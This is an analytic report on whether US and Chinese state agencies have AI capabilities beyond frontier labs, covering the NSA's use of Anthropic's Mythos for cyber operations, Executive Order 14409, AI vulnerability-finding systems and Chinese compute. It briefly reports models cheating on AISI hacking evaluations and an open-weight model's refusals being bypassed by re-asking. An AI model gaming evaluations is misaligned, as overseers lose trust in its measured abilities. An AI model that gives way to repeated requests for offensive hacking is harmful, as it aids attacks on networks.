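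### The dispute over permitted uses

By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the contract. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) dates the dispute to January 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Senior officials told the *Times* that Anthropic had given them 25 pages of restrictions, which months of negotiation reduced to two. The company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight.

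Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented these two conditions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at a meeting in February. Hegseth replied that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles. In early March the administration labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which put an American company in the same category as the Chinese firm Huawei. Anthropic sued, and by June two courts had issued contradictory rulings.

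Pentagon officials said in August that they had replaced Claude in close to 100% of the military systems that had used it, and had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven. In mid-July the Air Force gave contractors until September 1 to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems, but within a month it told them they could wait.

The officials said the replacements were other frontier models. The Pentagon could drop one supplier because several others sold something similar. If the military had owned an equally good general model, this would have been an obvious time to use it, since doing so would have ended the argument about who sets the rules. OpenAI, which continued to work with the Pentagon, added safety clauses to its own deal after a public backlash.

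### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the action against Anthropic should have applied to it too. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on April 19, cited two unnamed sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview anyway. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organizations and named only 12 of them. One of the sources said other parts of the department were also using it.

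Access to the model gave the NSA an advantage over most of the US government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks and power plants, did not have the model, according to two sources in another Axios *Scoop* (2026). The NSA had no such advantage over its British counterparts, who said they had access through Britain's AI Security Institute.

White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved the exception for the NSA, according to a *Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. One reason was the chip shortage on classified networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May that intelligence officials hoped the Anthropic contract would lead to an agreement with OpenAI. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division declined to comment because the work was classified.

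The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems and then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic. In early June the *Financial Times* reported that the agency was using the model for offensive operations, with help from about six Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the arrangement. These sources said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model.

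The *Times* gave a more cautious account in August. The officials it cited, also mostly unnamed, said the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the military's defenses and look for possible weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Finding a weakness is a step toward breaking in, so the two accounts are compatible, but no named official has confirmed that the NSA used Mythos in an attack.

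The arrangement proved fragile in June. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could not provide its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners, including its own foreign employees. The restriction was meant to keep the models from foreign adversaries, but Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from everyone, according to America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. Some NSA analysts then learned that they would lose access to one of the models.

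The loss was only partial, and DiMolfetta's account of it comes from two unnamed people. One said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous agreements. A US official told *The Economist*'s defense editor that the agency's red teams, which test its security by trying to break in, had lost Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program. So different parts of the NSA seem to have had different rights to Anthropic's models.

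The Commerce Department relaxed the controls on June 26, allowing access for trusted partners to resume, so the interruption may have lasted only about two weeks. DiMolfetta reported in August that the administration had lifted the restrictions affecting the NSA.

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, recalled the NSA's director telling him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The same official said Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. Warner's version, if accurate, would be good evidence that the NSA had no comparable tool, since the agency would presumably have used one to find and fix the same holes. The official's correction leaves it unclear how much Mythos found.

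### Executive Order 14409

Meanwhile, the government was trying to make early access routine. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set a 60-day deadline for two measures.

The order provides for a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. The order also provides for a voluntary arrangement under which developers can ask whether a model they are still developing will qualify, give the government access to it, and help choose the outside partners who get it early. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release.

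Access can begin up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". These partners may get the model long before the public does, so the government's lead over the public can be much longer than a month. Suppose a lab finishes a model at the start of January, gives it to the government in March, to trusted partners in April and to everyone in July. The government would be four months ahead of the public and two months behind the lab. Breaking Defense reported that Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to that draft, said the shorter period let labs take part without delaying their releases.

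The order also lets developers attach conditions about confidentiality and use, so a lab could allow testing while refusing everything else.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's AI policy, thinks the order misses the most capable models. The arrangement covers models that a company plans to release to others, but the company's staff may use a better one internally for months. The institute estimated that in early 2026 these internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. It proposed giving the government access as soon as a model matches or surpasses the best one otherwise available inside the company, which would remove most of the government's lag.

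CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and had already tested some unreleased models before the order, so the institute goes too far in calling these models "entirely unknown" to the government. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to provide early access too, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reported that CAISI would test versions without the usual safeguards. Testing them could reveal abilities that ordinary users never see, even after release.

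It is unclear how much the new arrangement added in its first months. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that in August the White House discussed it with the leading companies but announced no agreements and kept the testing standards secret.

### What "access" may mean

On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He said the NSA had used AI in various forms for decades, but called the newer models' capabilities a "transformative change". He did not say which models the agency used or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

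DiMolfetta points out that "access" could refer to several arrangements, and they would leave the NSA in quite different positions:

- **A service that the company controls.** The agency gets new versions quickly, but the company can withdraw them.
- **A copy in a government environment.** The company can't simply switch it off from outside, though a ban or the end of a contract could still stop its use. The copy also becomes outdated unless the company supplies new versions.
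- **Access for security testing.** The agency can learn what the model could do to classified networks, but may have no right to use it for intelligence work.

Testing access would be the easiest way to satisfy Kosiba's wish for "all" models, because it requires the least from the companies. It would also help an agency that has to decide which models are dangerous.

In December VandeHei reported that this oversight was already stricter than the public knew. He said the government examined unreleased models, occasionally slowed them down, and had rejected or pulled back several. He compared the practice to "a secret regulatory regime" but did not name the models or a source for the claim.

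The account is plausible because the labs did tell the NSA about their cryptographic discoveries. But Executive Order 14409 does not authorize the government to block a release. If officials blocked one, they must have relied on the companies' cooperation or on some other power, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic in June.

Delaying the public release of a model that the NSA can already use extends the agency's lead over the public but does not reduce its lag behind the lab that built it.

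### Whether the agencies would need these models if they had better ones

Officials' efforts to keep Mythos suggest that the NSA had no equally good general model. The White House had to make an exception for a company that the Pentagon was fighting in court. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. A senior official who had recently left the government told the *Times* that shutting off the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". According to the *Times*, the government had already spent billions on AI for weapons and for testing military networks, but it did most of that work without anticipating what Mythos could do.

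An agency with a secret model might still want commercial ones for comparison, to know how quickly the companies were catching up. The NSA also now has to test the companies' models for the government. Kosiba's request is therefore weak evidence that the NSA depends on commercial models. But comparison alone would not require half a dozen company engineers to adapt Mythos to the agency's work.

Defense is another good reason for agencies to use commercial models. Foreign hackers are likely to use these models or similar ones, so it makes sense for an agency to attack its own network with the same tools first. The NSA initially used Mythos this way, but later used it to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, where a better secret model would have been more useful.

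The NSA might also use a commercial model as cover for its own AI. If it broke into a foreign network with its own system, people who knew it had Mythos could attribute the break-in to Mythos. Showing no interest in the best commercial models would also attract suspicion. But the NSA could have maintained this cover with a less controversial supplier, and without letting outside engineers see what it needed.

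Compartmentalization is a more convincing explanation. A small group could have a powerful secret model that most NSA staff are not cleared to know about. Those staff would then need Mythos and would sincerely fight to keep it. The existence of a secret model could then be consistent with nearly everything officials have said, but only if that model did little for the rest of the agency, including the people who defend its most sensitive networks.

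The NSA's dependence on Anthropic has probably declined since April. OpenAI and other developers have introduced models with similar hacking abilities, and the June directive encouraged agencies to buy from several suppliers. An agency could also fall back on an open-weight model, which no company can withdraw once the agency has a copy. The best open-weight models were less than a year behind the frontier in mid-2026, according to Semafor, so even an agency that lost every commercial service could have stayed within about a year of the frontier without training its own model.

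## Specialized hacking systems and general models

An agency whose general models are months behind the frontier might still be ahead at a specific task. Hacking is the most likely one, since intelligence agencies have decades of experience with it and a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. Most of the public evidence is about the first step in hacking, finding flaws in software, which attackers and defenders do in much the same way.

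### What goes into a specialized system

The core of the system is a base model, which reads code and flags possible flaws. The scaffold spreads the search over many copies of the model and gives them tools, some of which are much older than language models. A fuzzer, for example, runs a program on millions of slightly altered inputs and records which ones crash it, while other software traces how data moves through the code. The developer may also have private examples of past flaws, which it can use to train the model further. Finally, the system tests each suspected flaw automatically, so people don't waste time on false alarms.

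Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes such a system, used on the Firefox browser. Mozilla's early experiments, with models such as GPT-4, produced too many false alarms to be practical. This changed once models could write and run their own tests. The scaffold now assigns each copy of the model a file and tells it, in essence, that the file contains a bug, which it should find and demonstrate. Other software removes duplicate reports and sends the rest to the engineers who fix the bugs.

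Automatic checking also helps a model during the search. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 60 tasks that each required finding an input that makes a real program run a hard-to-reach part of its code. On average, the models succeeded 19.3% of the time when they had only the code and 36.4% when they could also ask a checker how close they were.

### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two public contests for automatic hacking systems. Seven teams competed for nearly $4 million in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The winner, Mayhem, did not use a language model. It found and repaired flaws in small programs that the organizers had written for a simplified operating system. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would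 be the first machine to enter a well-known hacking tournament for humans. Mayhem finished last, although it was ahead of some human teams at times.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws. The seven finalists combined fuzzers and other conventional tools with models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and fixed 25%.

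The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counted 25. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams found 83 more in a follow-up program that ended in March 2026.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be as small as judging whether a warning was valid. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists $359,000 in computing and model costs for the final round. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 flaws in DARPA's count (54 planted and 18 real), including the cost of repairs.

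Specialization seems to have mattered less to the results than reliability. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer could detect 34 of the 63 planted flaws in good conditions. The finalists found 22 that it missed, mostly by using language models, but several systems stopped working partway through. The winner, Team Atlanta, built most of its lead after its closest rivals dropped out. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

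They also compared two ways of using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repair the planted flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, repaired 33, and a simple agent designed for security repairs fixed 31. The finalists' larger systems fixed 16 flaws that neither could, so elaborate scaffolds still had some value.

Only two teams trained open-weight models specially for the contest, and only one of them used the result. Zhang and colleagues explain that writing good instructions for the companies' models was cheaper and more predictable. Training data was also hard to get, which would be less of a problem for an intelligence agency with its own exploits. The contest is therefore better evidence about what a well-funded outsider would do than about what the NSA could do.

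### What general models found in 2026

A general model had an early success in 2024 with Google's Big Sleep. The system gave a model a debugger and tools for reading and running code, and found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that extensive fuzzing had missed (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*).

Anthropic's Mythos Preview found flaws on a much larger scale. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company and about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model rated 6,202 suspected flaws as high or critical. By May 22, security experts had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic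 had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 75.

Bruce Schneier doubted the project partly because so few flaws had been repaired. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had already answered part of this in its update, explaining that publishing details before users install the fixes would put them at risk, and that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for making repairs.

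The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has independently compared Mythos with other models. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three.

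These results show that Mythos was better than earlier models at carrying out an attack, but Schneier was disputing a slightly different ability. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so individual scores warrant some caution.

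### Separating the scaffold from the model

Mozilla's engineers credit both a better model and improvements to their own scaffold for an increase in the number of security flaws found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148, and Mythos found 271 in Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Mozilla was building and improving the scaffold in the meantime, so how much each change contributed can't be determined from these figures.

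Shi and colleagues varied the two separately. With Claude Code as the scaffold for every model, success rates ranged from 23.3% to 55.0%. The scaffold made at least as much difference when the model stayed the same:

| Model | Terminus 2, a generic scaffold | Scaffold from the model's maker | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
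| GLM-5.2 | 10.0% | Not tested | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Not tested | Not tested | 55.0% |

Moving Qwen3.7-Max from Terminus 2 to Claude Code raised its score by 30 percentage points, and replacing the model with its successor added another 25. Each model had only one attempt per task, and the test measured how well it could steer a program to a chosen place, which is only part of finding a flaw. Even so, an agency with a poor scaffold would waste much of a good model's ability. But the best scaffold in the test was a commercial product for ordinary programming, so a good scaffold need not be secret or specialized.

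A scaffold may matter less as models improve. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran four models on a real program, first with minimal instructions and then with detailed ones and a map of how the program's parts connect. With the added help, the severity-weighted total of confirmed flaws rose by 86% for the small model Gemma-4-31B, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four. Each figure is an average of two runs, and a model's results could change by a third from one run to the next, but the pattern is consistent with strong models working out for themselves what weaker ones need to be told.

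Tests of ordinary programming give similar results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding systems, found that a frontier model with a very simple scaffold already solves about 74% of a standard set of programming tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), changing the scaffold mainly changed how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) were used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

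### The case for a lead in one niche

An agency could use its own private exploits and records of real intrusions to train a company's model or an open-weight one. No agency has published a test of how much this material improves a model, but the material is probably the hardest advantage for a lab to copy.

Permission to remove a model's refusals is a weaker advantage. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task during testing, but asking again a few times was enough. Anthropic lets approved security professionals use its models without some safeguards, and OpenAI has offered such professionals a special model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported.

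Money could help more, because an agency can concentrate it on one target. Mythos Preview kept improving on AISI's simulated attack as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. A run of that length with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so $10 million would pay for more than 100,000 such runs. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to Glasswing and related users, but those credits had to cover a great deal of software. Few companies would spend $10 million looking for flaws in one foreign army's equipment.

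An agency may not need the best system to gain a lead. Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran 24 combinations of models and agent software on the same program and confirmed 265 security flaws. The most successful combination, which used the open-weight model GLM-5.3, found only 160 of them in two runs, and 38 of the 265 were each found by only one model. An agency that searches with many models, or in an unusual way, could therefore find a flaw that a better system has missed. It would be ahead in knowing about that flaw but not in general hacking ability, and its lead would last only until someone else found the flaw or the software's maker fixed it.

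### How soon a general model would catch up

The argument against a lasting lead is that general models improve quickly. A decade ago the best automatic system used no language model, but by 2025 all seven finalists in DARPA's second contest relied on general ones. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could do reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI used the same simple scaffold and token limit throughout, so the improvement came from the models.

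This rate gives a rough idea of what specialization is worth. Suppose an agency's private additions let a model do tasks *g* times as long as the same model can do in a lab's own best scaffold. General models would need this long to catch up:

head start = 4.7 months × log₂(g)

A twofold gain equals 4.7 months of progress, and a fourfold gain equals 9.4 months. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. An agency that starts from one of these models would need a gain of 1.8 to 2.8 times to catch up, and a fourfold gain would put it about two to five months ahead. These figures may be too favorable to the agency, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the earlier trend predicted. An agency with access to a lab's best model, as the NSA had with Mythos, would avoid most of this disadvantage.

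The agency could also keep its additions and replace the model. Mozilla found swapping models trivial once its system was running, and each better model improved every stage of the work. But private data, tools and automatic checks are likely to stay useful for longer than instructions. Galea Curmi and Wilde mention that the security company XBOW had to rewrite its instructions to get the full benefit of Claude Opus 4.7. *Harness Engineering* describes an experiment in which better tools and long-term memory raised a coding system's score, while changes to its general instructions lowered it. The improved scaffold also worked with models from four different families.

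A direct test would compare two systems with the same base model and budget, only one of which had an agency's exploits and operational records. Both would attack defended networks that neither had seen. If the system with the agency's material did clearly better, and stayed ahead after both switched to a newer model, a lasting niche lead would be plausible. If the newer model in an ordinary scaffold beat the older model with the agency's material, the agency's lead would last only until the next release or two.

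Outsiders can't run that test, but they could use captured tools for a rougher one. When a security company catches a state using an unknown flaw, researchers could search the vulnerable software with models trained before the discovery. If a search using little computing power finds the flaw, the agency probably knew nothing that a lab couldn't have learned. If the best models fail on many captured tools, even after long searches using a lot of computing power, states are probably still ahead in this niche.

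## Chinese state capability beyond the leading private firms

China's best-known AI models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which trail the American labs by several months. The Chinese military or security services could therefore have a secret model that is better than any of these and still be behind the American labs.

Few people outside China claim to know of a Chinese state model more capable than those of the leading private firms. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, thinks it quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He was warning against American complacency and did not point to a particular program. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, to their knowledge, the leading commercial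 labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models. Their view carries more weight because they have read thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, though a secret program would be unlikely to solicit bids publicly.

### State laboratories, the military and the spy agency

Government-backed laboratories once trained some of China's largest models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That year Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen helped Huawei train a language model with 200 billion parameters on Huawei chips. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the Intern family of open-weight models.

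Private companies have since overtaken these laboratories, partly with the same people. Tang Jie, who led the WuDao project, co-founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, founded Moonshot. The state laboratories publish much of their work, so a large program would be hard to hide there, but they could lend experienced staff to a secret program elsewhere. The military's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which designed the Tianhe supercomputers, could also lend staff.

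The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, does much of its hacking through regional branches and contractors. US prosecutors said in 2024 that APT31, the group that had copied one of the Equation Group's tools, worked for the ministry's branch in Hubei province. Files leaked that year from the company i-Soon showed that it sold hacking services to the ministry, the police and the military. Neither case involved a large AI model. There is very little public information about the ministry's own AI work, so most of the evidence below is about the military.

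Chinese agencies can demand more of private companies than American agencies can. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. Under its military-civil fusion policy, the government pushes companies and universities to share technology with the military. Since September 2021, technology companies have also had to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. If state hackers see those reports, they have a steady supply of material for exploits, which an ordinary AI lab would find hard to match.

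Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and went to court. A Chinese company could hardly do the same, so a state agency could ask DeepSeek or Moonshot for an unreleased model, or have one built to order, and outsiders might never hear of it. But such easy access to a company's best model would also give the agency less reason to train its own.

### What the military asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests and contracts. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined 2,857 awards for AI-related work made to 1,560 organizations in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes with defense ties were eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners. But among the 338 organizations that won at least twice, nearly three-quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership.

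Language models became prominent in these documents after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from the preceding six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a tiny share of the notices on the platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). It could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had collected (BusinessWorld).

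McFaul and Bresnick give examples of military requests. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a hacker training ground that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack". In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. A military laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to use two fairly small models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Sixteen chips are enough to run and adapt such models but far too few to train a frontier model.

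In their papers, military researchers also treat DeepSeek as the model to work with. NUDT researchers recommended it for electronic warfare. Experts at an army academy objected that DeepSeek's R1 was too big for small drones, and the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others worried about leaks and tests with very small samples. Cheung and Lau also report that a senior designer who had worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighter jets praised DeepSeek and said his team was using it.

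The fighter designer's praise for DeepSeek is perhaps the best evidence that the state has no superior model, because people working on advanced fighters would be among the first to get one if the military were sharing it at all. But the praise appeared in Chinese news reports while officials were celebrating DeepSeek as a national achievement, so it may have been partly political. Compartmentalization could also keep a model away from aircraft engineers, and the public documents reveal little about the Ministry of State Security.

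*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. An army that relies on those models therefore gets no lead in general ability over any other army that downloads them.

### The supercomputers missing from the public ranking

China has concealed a lead in computing before. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of equations (the Linpack test), and entry is voluntary. In 2019 China provisionally submitted two machines with scores of about 260 and 315 petaflops (million billion calculations per second), then withdrew them before the list came out, according to an HPCwire report cited in Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*. The American machine Summit led the published list with 148.6 petaflops.

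In March 2021, a Chinese supercomputer called Sunway OceanLight reportedly scored 1.05 exaflops. The Next Platform's *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* attributes this figure to an anonymous source and links the secrecy to tensions over American trade restrictions. FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500* reports that the computing expert David Kahaner gave the same figure that November and described a second exascale machine, Tianhe-3. Scientists who used the machines also published papers from which outsiders could work out the machines' general design, according to an expert quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*.

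The first American exascale machine, Frontier, joined the list in May 2022. If OceanLight's score is right, China was ahead by about 14 months.

Some people doubt the score. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* points out that OceanLight reached only 1.2 exaflops in a physics simulation that used less precise numbers, which most computers handle about twice as fast. But the technical notes in Lockwood's *New Sunway* cite one source for the claim that OceanLight's processors are no faster with such numbers. If so, 1.2 exaflops would be close to the machine's limit of 1.3 and consistent with the score. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the Linpack test, said the machines' performance "remains a mystery" because nobody had submitted results (South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*).

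Chinese state media reported three prototypes of these machines in 2018, so China did not hide that it was building them. It withheld their speed, which became public within about eight months. The machines were also small by the standards of AI in 2026. OceanLight's processors are about four times as fast in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI as in the more precise arithmetic of Linpack. Its peak of 1.3 exaflops in Linpack's arithmetic is therefore about 5.1 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which roughly 5,200 H100s could match. Colossus 2, the American data center, has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, or more than 200 OceanLights.

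### How much a secret site could take

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is more current evidence of what China can build. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They think only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it. The campus probably serves many kinds of customers, and satellite images can't show whether the military is one of them.

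Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's cost at $6.4 billion and its electrical power at 170 MW. By these figures, Horinger needs about 2.4 times as much money and electrical power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing. A hidden Chinese site would have to be correspondingly larger, which would make it harder to disguise.

China's main shortage is of AI chips. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. It is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, Epoch AI estimates. In September 2026, Huawei postponed global sales of its AI chips because Chinese customers already wanted more than it could supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei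 shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Any chips that went to a secret program would therefore leave fewer for other customers.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* provides a basis for estimating that expense. It puts the country's total compute at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-made chips account for about 904,000 of these, legally imported chips for 460,000 and smuggled chips for 452,000. Chinese companies use the remaining 1 million or so remotely, in data centers abroad. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute Chinese models need for training and use, came to nearly the same total.

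A secret program could most easily use the 1.8 million inside China. One reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is about 1.6 million H100s, reasonably close to ChinaTalk's figure. If the state took a tenth or half of those 1.8 million for one site, the result would be:

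| Share taken | Secret site | Compared with Colossus 2 | Electricity, if as inefficient as Horinger | Left for others, including chips abroad | Left for others, without chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 182,000 H100s | 17% | About 380 MW | 2.66 million | 1.63 million |
| Half | 908,000 H100s | 83% | About 1.9 GW | 1.93 million | 0.91 million |

These figures may be somewhat low. ChinaTalk counted 650,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, whereas Cottier and Bye put sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026. But China's chips have many different designs, and a training run that mixes them would waste some of their computing power.

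A tenth would make a useful secret site, more than twice the size of Horinger, and would reduce everyone else's computing power by only about 6%. It would probably be enough to train a model like those of the Chinese companies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a food-delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Even if all of those chips were as powerful as the 910C, together they would equal only 38,000 H100s.

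Overtaking the American labs would be much harder. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s for research and training. A Chinese program with the equivalent of 182,000 would have to get almost five times as much out of each chip just to match OpenAI's research of a year earlier. If the program took half the domestic supply, it would have about as much computing power as OpenAI had then, but everyone else in China would lose about a third of theirs, and companies that already complain of shortages would have to ration their services.

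A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 could make the loss worse. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses to send chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

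Chinese companies have more than a third of their computing power abroad. If they lost all of it and the state then took half of the rest, they would have about 0.9 million H100s, a third of what they started with. Beijing would be giving up most of its commercial AI industry's growth for one secret project. It could spread the burden over time by taking new chips as Huawei makes them, or by running the project in computing centers it already operates.

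### How far Chinese models trail American ones

A state that relied on its companies' models would share their lag. The lowest estimate of that lag is 90 days, from one of Reuters's sources (Geo News). The highest is from late November, when *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

Part of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If the open model had to match the closed model's score, the average gap would be six months. For Chinese models alone, Epoch AI finds an average gap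 of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

The date of the comparison matters too, because each release can suddenly narrow the gap. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched an American one within 93 days. It was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a separate index. Estimates of the gap usually measure how long ago the Americans had a model as good as China's best one now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the time China will need to match today's best American model, which could be longer, especially if China is losing access to chips.

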